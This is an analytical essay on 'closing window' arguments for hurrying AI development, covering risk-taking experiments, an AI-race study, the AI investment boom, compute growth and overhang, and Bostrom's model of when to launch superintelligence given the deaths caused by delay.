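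Some of the evidence on real scarcity comes from Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*. They asked about 100 shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about a financial problem, such as a car repair, and then tested their reasoning and self-control. Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well when the repair cost $150, but the poorer shoppers did considerably worse when it cost $1,500. The researchers found the same pattern in two further experiments of about the same size, including one in which they paid people for correct answers.

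Mani and colleagues also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who are paid once a year and so are much poorer just before the harvest than just after it. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 reasoning problems before the harvest and 5.45 after it. The researchers concluded that nutrition, work effort and stress could not explain the gap.

The mall results are disputed. Mani and colleagues had split the shoppers into "rich" and "poor" at the median income. Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten reanalysed the data using each person's actual income and no longer found clear support for the effect. Mani and colleagues replied that it held up across the experiments taken together. The payday studies also tested thinking ability and found no difference before and after payday. Even if scarcity does impair reasoning, it doesn't follow that people take more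 risks, because a tired or worried person may misjudge a gamble in either direction.

### People who are short of time

In experiments on time pressure, participants usually have a few seconds to make each choice. Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann (2013) tested its effect on gambles that offered only gains, only losses, or a mixture. When people could only gain, they were about as averse to risk under time pressure as without it. When they could only lose, they normally preferred to gamble on avoiding the loss, but became cautious under time pressure. For mixed gambles, the effect depended on how the researchers described the gambles.

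Michael Kirchler and colleagues (2017) ran larger experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries. Some participants had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait before answering. Those in a hurry took more risk with losses, the reverse of what Kocher's group had found, and somewhat less risk with gains, although the result for gains was weaker. The comparison was not quite the same as in the Kocher study, because making people wait may also change their choices. Still, the direction of the effect is unsettled for losses, which seem closest to the fear of missing a window.

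Random error may explain some of the confusion. Suppose that people normally choose the risky option 10 per cent of the time, but hurry turns a third of their choices into coin flips. They will then choose it about 23 per cent of the time and seem more willing to take risks. If they normally take an attractive gamble 90 per cent of the time, the same amount of error lowers the figure to about 77 per cent, and they seem more cautious. Their attitude to risk hasn't changed in either case. Kirchler's group tried to separate errors from preferences statistically, but many simpler comparisons of hurried and unhurried choices can't do this. Random error could be one reason why *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* and the experiment described in *Stochastic representation decision theory* have opposite results.

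Two of the experiments that Shah and colleagues repeated tested a different condition, having too little time to finish a task. Players in a quiz had either 15 or 50 seconds per round, and some could borrow time from later rounds. In the larger of the two repetitions, which had 1,439 participants, those with 15 seconds borrowed 29 per cent of their total time and those with 50 seconds borrowed 8 per cent. The players with little time scored best when they couldn't borrow and worst when they owed interest on the time they borrowed. In the other experiment, borrowing shortened the later rounds straight away. The players with little time built up debt and, as it grew, borrowed a slightly larger share of the time they had left.

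An AI team might do something similar by postponing security work to meet a launch date, if the work will take twice as long once the system is in use. The extra time would make this a mistake even if nothing dangerous happened in the meantime, but it is risk taking only if the postponed work would have protected someone.

The experiment by Kolling and colleagues, in which people gambled more when they were short of a points target, comes closer to a closing window than either of these. Players had a limited number of turns but did not have to rush any single decision. A government with a year to decide on its AI policy is in much the same position, so we can learn little about what it will do from experiments with seven-second limits.

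### Being behind in a contest

Many closing-window arguments about AI involve a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people in contests often take more risk when doing so improves their standing, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. According to the review, the effect varies with the rules, with past results and between men and women. Evidence from professionals, who compete for higher stakes than participants in experiments, shows how much it can vary.

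Weightlifting is unusually good for studying how falling behind affects risk taking, because lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it, so researchers can measure the risk they choose separately from how well they perform. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) found in data from international competitions that the lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk. The leaders took less, and so did those far down the rankings, presumably because one bold lift would seldom get them a medal. Lifters near the top also tended to underperform, even though they had the most to gain from a successful lift.

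If AI developers behaved the same way, we'd expect the most dangerous shortcuts from a company close behind the leader, and much less danger from one that was years behind.

Fund managers have a similar incentive to gamble, because investors move money to the funds with the best results for the year. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks (1996) studied 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised the volatility of their returns in the second half by more than funds that were ahead did. For some time this was a standard example of losers taking risks to catch up.

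Jeffrey Busse (2001) then repeated the analysis with daily returns, which measure volatility much more precisely than monthly ones, and the pattern disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a statistical bias in the monthly figures. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele (2009) found that managers who were behind at mid-year took more risk when they were unlikely to lose their jobs, in the hope of a bonus, and less risk when dismissals were common.

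This fits the calculations about fallbacks. Falling behind leads managers to gamble on a good year if they would keep their jobs after a bad one, but to avoid risk if a further loss would get them sacked.

### An experiment with a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han designed their experiment around AI development. They recruited participants online and paired them as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

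The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned points each round. They got 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Unsafe moves carried a risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings from the race, but only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, someone who chose Unsafe half the time ran a 30 per cent risk.

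The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a menu of six lotteries like the one in the payday study, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at either level of risk, and those who picked riskier lotteries were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

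The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than the other groups, which suggests that people paid some attention to the danger. But 69 per cent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The differences between risk levels were no longer significant in the regressions, which controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

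The headline findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which the researchers chose after their main predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players chose Unsafe more often when their rival had just done so. A player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe had an estimated chance of about 65 to 70 per cent after seeing the rival choose it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, although this pattern was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

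The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. This pattern was barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that included each player's first-round choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that left it out. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

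The estimate also changes direction depending on what the players had just done. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe change with each extra step a player is ahead. If falling behind always encouraged unsafe choices, every entry would be "lower".

| What the players had just chosen | First-round choice left out | First-round choice included |
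|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 21% lower | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 4% lower | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 23% higher | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 28% higher | 23% higher |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. This may be partly because people get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leader in a pair is often someone who likes that option anyway. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of position, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates shouldn't be read as causal. In a different model, which they had planned before collecting the data to test the prediction about risk attitudes, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor position (p = 0.064) was significant at the usual 5% level.

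Matching a rival's Unsafe move may also have been sensible. In a nine-round race in the group with the 90 per cent maximum, against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once runs a 10 per cent risk of losing everything but otherwise wins outright, and averages about 99 points. Choosing Unsafe every time averages only about 12, because the setback becomes so likely. The prize went to whoever was ahead by any margin, so a player whose rival had just gained half a step had a strong reason to win it back.

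Trailing players had another reason to choose Unsafe. Because losers could not suffer a setback, the move had no downside for them unless they went on to catch up, and it always earned them more in the round itself. The researchers suggest that the players feared falling behind, but the choices are at least as consistent with players noticing what the rules rewarded. The lottery choices did not predict anything, which also supports this second explanation.

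### From these studies to laboratories and governments

The AI-race experiment can't be used to judge whether competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group developed the same technology alone. Participants also didn't face a closing window in the full sense. The race could end at any time after the fifth round, but the chance of its ending never rose, and the researchers didn't vary what players believed about how long they had.

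Unlike the dangers of AI development, the experiment's setbacks hurt only the player who caused them, and only if that player won or tied. A company in third place could release a system that harms the public without ever catching up with the leaders. Much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision, which gives the company less reason to be careful than the players had. But a company that is behind still has staff, investors and a reputation to lose, whereas a trailing player risked almost nothing by choosing Unsafe.

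Participants also saw what their rivals had done in each round, whereas AI companies have to guess how much safety testing their competitors do, often from rumours and release dates. If managers respond to a rival's shortcuts as the players did, a company could lower its standards because it wrongly believes a competitor has done so. Independent checks on safety work would help prevent this, and Fernández Domingos and Han want to test transparency and monitoring, among other measures, next.

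The players made each choice alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2. In a large company, a decision to shorten safety tests would normally pass through several managers, some of whom might object. Involving more people could slow down a bad decision, or make one easier if everyone assumes somebody else has checked the danger. None of these experiments tests which is more likely.

The fund managers and weightlifters are probably a better guide than the online players, since they were skilled people with careers at stake. Their behaviour suggests asking what a particular AI company would lose by coming second and what its leaders would lose if there were an accident. If coming second would ruin the company and an accident would mostly hurt outsiders, the company will probably take more risk as a rival pulls ahead. If the executives would lose their jobs over an accident but still have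 a profitable business in second place, being behind might make them more careful. The same questions apply to a government, though its leaders may care more about the next election than the country's position in five years.

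## The argument for building while the investment boom lasts

Some supporters of fast AI development see the present boom as a rare combination of investors willing to fund enormous projects, talented people who want to work on them, and a public that mostly tolerates the disruption. Since any of these could change, they argue that developers should build as much as possible now. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* made a version of this case in 2025. By then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had agreed to deals for $1.4 trillion of infrastructure while reporting $13 billion of revenue. The article called this a bubble and predicted that it would end in recession and bankruptcies, but argued that it could still be worth having.

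The main risk of building during the boom is that investors lose their money. A power station that nobody needs is a waste, but it doesn't endanger the public as a badly tested AI system might, so a good argument for risking overbuilding isn't automatically a good argument for testing AI systems less.

### How a boom makes other projects safer

In *Boom* (2024), the technology investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber defend bubbles in which people bet that the future will be very different from the past. They think such bubbles do far less harm than the housing bubble that burst in 2008 and are useful mainly for coordination. In the 1990s, for example, internet providers and search engines made online shops a better investment. The shops encouraged businesses funded by advertising, whose free content gave people more reason to pay for an internet connection.

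Suppose a power station costs 10 and will earn 15 if somebody builds data centres nearby, but nothing otherwise. With a 50 per cent chance of data centres, it earns 7.5 on average and isn't worth building. If a boom raises that chance to 80 per cent, it earns 12 on average and is worth building, although nobody has become more tolerant of risk. But if the data-centre builders hesitate, the power station is no longer worth building, and without it the data centres look like a worse investment too. This feedback is a fairly good reason to think a funding window could close suddenly.

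Hobart and Huber also welcome the greater risk tolerance that comes with enthusiasm, and they call the fear of missing out "sometimes a healthy instinct". This view is harder to defend, since people who invest out of fear may have misjudged the odds. The blogger Bayesian Investor, reviewing *Boom* (2024), found the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because the book redefines "bubble". People in a harmful bubble may also believe that the future will be different, so a good bubble is hard to recognise before it ends.

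Stratechery offers virtual reality as an example of what happens without a bubble. From late 2020, Meta's virtual-reality division took in $10.8 billion and spent $83.2 billion, and Stratechery says that many start-ups would probably have invented more. But the division may also have lost money because few people want to wear a headset.

### What manias left behind, and who paid

*Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, a 2002 book by the economist Carlota Perez, gives the best-known account of what survives a bubble. In her account, speculators first pay for new infrastructure, often at a loss, and the rest of the economy learns to use it after a crash.

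American railways are a common example. Hobart and Huber note that a quarter of the system was in bankruptcy by 1894, but the tracks remained and kept freight cheap. A century later, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than their traffic could justify, and many went bankrupt. Internet companies then built their businesses using fibre that, according to Stratechery, was practically free. Shareholders and lenders paid for much of this construction, while later businesses and their customers got most of the benefit. *On the Bubble*, a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that such manias leave us all better off, but adds that people who bought in at the wrong time were ruined financially.

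These cases show that useful infrastructure can outlast the companies that build it. But they leave open whether a mania was the best way to get it, because nobody knows how much track or fibre steadier investment would have produced, or what else the lost money could have paid for.

The AI boom may also leave less behind. Much of the money goes on chips, which most large cloud companies write off over five years. Stratechery is more hopeful about chip factories and electricity supply, and Microsoft's finance chief put the life of the company's data-centre sites and power at 15 to 20 years. Chips may last longer than five years, though. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported that many AI chips were still in full use six to eight years after manufacture, and that the cost of renting a chip model from 2022 had risen by half since December 2025. But those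 figures date from a shortage, and after a crash old chips would have to compete with newer ones standing idle.

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as part of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, not as a new revolution. Plastics similarly arrived midway through the age of mass production. In her scheme, speculative building comes early in a revolution, so the AI boom doesn't fit it well. She wants governments to reconnect finance with the real economy and complains that capital markets work like "a global casino". People who cite her history in favour of the boom are drawing a conclusion that she doesn't draw.

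### How much computing power to buy

An AI company that joins the investment boom is making a bet about timing. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) argues that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, because falling behind threatens its existence while overinvesting costs only money. That may be true of Google, which has other large businesses, but overinvesting can also destroy a company that sells only AI.

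Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained the problem in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company already had to decide how much computing power it would want at the end of 2027. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year. But if Anthropic committed to spending that much on computing power and earned only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Revenue would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

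Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's hunch that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. Amodei answered that the revenue might come a year or two after the technology, or possibly five, and that being wrong by one year was enough to ruin a company. Patel pointed out that a competitor might buy the trillion dollars' worth. Amodei agreed that the competitor would gain something, but thought it might go bankrupt first. He had therefore bought enough for strong growth, though not for another tenfold rise every year. His reasoning is the opposite of the starving bird's, because a company that will probably survive on a moderate bet has good reason to refuse a larger one that could bankrupt it.

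Anthropic turned out to have bought too little compute. By April its customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. The company lost some business, but it could still buy more compute later. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the industry research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. This shows that missing a chance to buy early left the company much better off than bankruptcy would have, though it doesn't prove that Amodei judged the odds well, since demand could have fallen short instead.

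Lenders and suppliers bear part of the risk of building. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease, and Broadcom, which profits from their sale, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of it. Investors wanted 8.5 per cent interest on the part without that protection, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the rest. They will release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. If demand for AI collapsed, however, some of the losses would fall on the banks, insurers and funds that lend in this market.

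### The market falls of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the funding window looked as if it might be closing, and public tolerance seemed to be weakening too. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, The Next Web, November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 24/7 Wall St., December 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

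In early December, it was still unclear whether this had made AI companies more cautious or bolder. Epoch AI's spending figures for Anthropic end in September, and even the figures for the following months will mostly reflect earlier decisions, because companies order compute so far ahead. Share prices are also an imperfect guide to whether a company can raise money. Two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

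Amodei (November 2026) then announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He gave security and alignment as the reasons, and the company had just raised a record sum, so nervous markets probably didn't prompt the delay. If money played any part, having plenty of it may have made the delay easier.

The effect probably differs between companies. A company with several years of cash can postpone a project when borrowing becomes expensive. A company that must impress investors within six months or close might release a product early, just as a hungry bird takes a riskier source of food when the safer one won't keep it alive. To tell which is happening, we'd need data on cancelled orders and changes to testing schedules, particularly at the weaker companies.

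### What a latecomer gets

The technology will remain even if the money disappears, and someone who starts later can use better methods and cheaper tools. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and Epoch AI reported a 13-fold fall in a September 2026 headline. At the 13-fold rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

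This is a strong reason for a hospital or a small country not to panic about when to adopt AI, but a weaker one for a company that wants to build the best models. Patel suggested to Amodei that a developer who stopped training new models would stay profitable for perhaps two months, because customers would move to something better. And not everybody could wait, since prices fall partly because other people keep investing. The reply is strongest against the claim that society will lose AI if a particular group of investors loses patience. Stratechery's own remark that the best models often lead by weeks, not years, also counts against that claim.

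### If growth in computing power has to slow

A stronger version of the argument rests on the growth of compute rather than on investors' moods. This growth has driven much of the progress in AI, and it can't stay so fast forever. If advanced AI doesn't arrive while compute is growing this quickly, it may take much longer. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a breakthrough in a given year if none has happened yet, would be high now and lower later.

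Growth has already slowed somewhat. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may only have reflected a lull between generations of chips. A hundredfold increase takes five years at 2.5-fold annual growth and nearly 18 years at 1.3-fold.

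One cause is that larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, while a very large data centre takes one to three years and a new advanced chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, or about 2035 after allowing for longer delays.

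The supply of chips is another limit. So far AI companies have taken production away from phones, games and ordinary computers, but Wiblin expects AI to use a huge share of all chips by 2030, which would end that source of growth. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050. That forecast assumes AI hasn't become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, which looked much less likely after revenue rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says present trends could feasibly continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the more likely reasons they might not.

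People who expect this slowdown may still disagree about how to respond. Someone who wants advanced AI soon may want to push harder before growth slows, especially if they count the people who would die in the meantime, while someone who fears it may welcome the extra time for safety work. Wiblin expects slower growth after 2030 if advanced AI hasn't arrived by then, yet he argues that the benefits of deliberately slowing AI are close to outweighing the harms. He sees the alternative to building it now as reaching the same technology later and better prepared. The slowdown is a reason to hurry only if that outcome is much worse than getting there now.

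### Spare hardware and sudden jumps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a safety reason for starting early. He argued that reaching advanced AI sooner would probably make the transition more gradual, because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning hardware that AI could use but doesn't yet. Suppose researchers discover how to make AI do their own jobs. If AI companies already use nearly every suitable chip, they must wait for more before they can run many copies, but if a vast stock is available, capabilities could jump within weeks. A pause in AI research while chips kept improving might therefore make the eventual jump more dangerous.

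The argument assumes that the hardware will accumulate whether or not anyone develops AI. That was more plausible when games and ordinary computing drove most demand for chips. Wiblin says the cost of a given amount of compute fell by about 30 per cent a year over the past decade, so a fixed budget would buy about six times as much after five years. Annual additions that grow 2.5-fold a year increase almost a hundredfold over the same period. The boom thus creates far more hardware than falling prices alone would have.

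Critics point out that Altman's company then helped create the overhang. By early 2024 he was trying to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. His defenders can answer that chips in use aren't spare, and in 2026 customers were competing for them. But according to the same analysis, the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so one that found a much better method could try to rent or buy much more. The overhang is a sound objection to a pause that stops research but lets chip production continue. It isn't a reason to expand production, and it largely wouldn't apply to a pause that limited both.

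### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The slowest of these windows concerns population. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones starts from the idea that a larger population makes more discoveries. Birth rates in rich countries are already too low to keep their populations steady. His model predicts that if the world's population shrinks indefinitely, knowledge and living standards will level off while humanity gradually disappears. AI that could do research would remove this limit, which is why the result appeals to people who want to build it soon.

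In a simple version of the model, the stock of knowledge eventually reaches (1 + βg/n)^(1/β) times its present level, where g is the current yearly growth of knowledge, n is the yearly fall in population, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year, population falls by 1 per cent a year and β is 3, knowledge levels off at about 1.9 times its present level.

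Jones finds that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate may never recover, but the delay in his model unfolds over generations. With population falling by 1 per cent a year, postponing advanced AI for a decade would leave about 10 per cent fewer people to work on it, and a country could make up for that by training a slightly larger share of its people as researchers.

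## The argument that delay costs the lives of people now alive

A shrinking population would take generations to slow research down, but people are dying of old age now. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, more people would die with each year of delay, and launching it despite the danger might be better than waiting a long time. In his 2026 paper comparing superintelligence to risky surgery, Bostrom tries to work out how much danger would be acceptable.

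Bostrom argues from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, so it gives far more weight to humanity's survival. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible ethics, and wants to know what it implies.

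### Launching now or never

The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

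Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the break-even risk would be about 33 per cent.

The general rule allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance afterwards, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

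x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

When the yearly chance of dying is constant, it equals one divided by life expectancy, so m₀ here is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life also became twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent in the first case and from 33 to 67 per cent in the second.

The limits are this high because everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within decades. They also assume that everyone shares the benefit. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77 per cent, even though the other nine would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

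### How long to wait for a safer launch

Never launching is a weak alternative to compare with launching now, since people could launch later, when it is safer. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, and asks how long to wait before launching.

Let p be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Waiting has two benefits. It raises the chance of a successful launch, which is worth rp/m₁ years of life per year of waiting, and it provides one more year of ordinary life. Against this, each person has a chance m₀ of dying during the year, and so of losing what a launch would have been worth to them, (1 − p)/m₁. Waiting is better as long as

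rp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

People should therefore wait while the risk is above the figure on the right and launch when it gets there.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its remaining value each year, while 2.5 per cent of people die annually. The continuous rate r is then 0.105, and the formula gives a launch risk of 18.6 per cent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, which matches the wait Bostrom lists for this case.

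About 21 per cent of the people alive at the start would die of ordinary causes during the wait. Even so, a person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with an immediate launch. Life expectancy would be about 910 years instead of 700. Beyond 9.4 years, the extra deaths would outweigh the extra safety.

The now-or-never rule would have approved an immediate launch in this example, because 50 per cent is well below 97. But the 97 per cent figure is the risk above which an immediate launch would be worse than never launching, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the risk is low enough to launch now.

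The table gives the launch risk calculated from the formula, and the resulting wait, for different rates of safety progress. "None" means that, under the model, it is best to launch immediately.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
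| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If safety work removes only 1 per cent of a 50 per cent risk each year, a year's wait lowers the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5 per cent of people die. If it removes 90 per cent a year, the risk is nearly gone within two years and further delay brings little benefit. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, which applies if the risk falls by roughly 8 per cent a year.

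These two early launches carry very different risks. People launch after 1.7 years at a risk of about 1 per cent if progress is fast, but if it is slow they launch today and accept a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows how to measure. Two people who agree that the risk is 50 per cent should disagree by nine years about the launch date if one expects safety progress of 1 per cent a year and the other expects 10 per cent. The model also assumes that safety improves simply because time passes. If developers spent the wait making their systems more powerful, the risk could just as well rise.

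### What the extra years are worth

The calculations so far give a year of life in the thirtieth century the same weight as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that each year of life counts for about 3 per cent less than the one before it. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years at full value, and the 40 ordinary years are worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk in the now-or-never case from 97 to 44 per cent, which shows how much the original figure depended on years of life centuries away. In the worked example, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

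A better quality of life after a successful launch shortens the optimal wait, to 6.7 years if life is twice as good and to 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. However good that life would be, launching is never optimal in this example until the risk has fallen to about 34 per cent, which takes about three and a half years. Even someone who cares only about reaching that future should wait while waiting improves their chance of getting there.

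The effect of discounting also depends on the quality of life after launch. If life is no better than before, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the optimal wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years, because impatient people put less weight on distant centuries. If life is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because they want the better life to begin sooner.

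The last adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom models somebody who would accept only if winning multiplied their remaining life by about two and a half. This lengthens the 6.7-year wait to 8.4 years, with a launch risk of about 21 per cent. This aversion is fairly mild, and the estimates come from studies of how people value living longer, so people may feel quite differently when everyone they know is also at risk.

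### Hurry to the capability, then pause

Safety work may not progress steadily. Until a superintelligence is ready, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards they can test the superintelligence itself under restrictions, and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade once researchers have solved the easier problems.

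In one of his scenarios, the system will be ready in five years, and until then safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Once the system is ready, the yearly rate rises to 70 per cent for about three and a half months, falls to 25 per cent for a year, and then falls to 5 per cent and eventually 2. A risk that starts at 50 per cent falls to 39 per cent over the five years and to 20 per cent over the next 1.3 years, at which point launching is the best choice under the model.

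If somebody could make the system ready sooner, the best choice under the model would be to skip all five years and keep the 1.3-year pause. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26 per cent instead of 20, but launch would come five years earlier, and about 11 per cent of the people now alive would otherwise have died in those years.

The plan depends on the developer being able to pause. If a competitor close behind made a pause impossible, a developer who had rushed would launch at a risk of 50 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for one who had taken the full five years. Bostrom put the leading developer's advantage at a few months, which might cover the first burst of safety work but not the full 1.3-year pause. People who use his model to argue for speed therefore also need a credible plan for stopping, and speed may make stopping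 harder if it pushes rivals to hurry too.

He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, but he fears it might become permanent, push the work into military or secret projects, or require oppressive enforcement. A pause that came too early might also make people less willing to pause later. The delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 came before it had trained the model concerned, which is earlier than the late pause he has in mind.

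Bostrom also considers tests that give some indication of how dangerous the system is. People can then improve on a fixed launch date by launching early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. Under his assumptions, testing lengthens the average pause in the scenario above from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. The benefit depends on whether those in charge would postpone a launch after a bad result.

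### A different window for each person

The 2.5 per cent yearly death rate is an average over people with very different life expectancies. Someone who can expect another ten years has a yearly risk of dying of about 10 per cent, if we still assume that the risk is constant. In the example with a 50 per cent initial risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, that person should want a launch in about four months. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. In reality, a young person's risk of dying is very low at first, so they could reasonably wait even longer.

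Each of these windows is limited by one person's lifespan, as it is for the ninety-year-old who hopes for a cure for ageing. For humanity as a whole, a launch in 30 years could be as good as one today, or better if it was safer.

The poor and the sick have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them will die before the odds improve. Although populations in poor countries are younger, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Bostrom argues that anyone who gives priority to the worse off should therefore favour an earlier launch than the calculation for an average person suggests.

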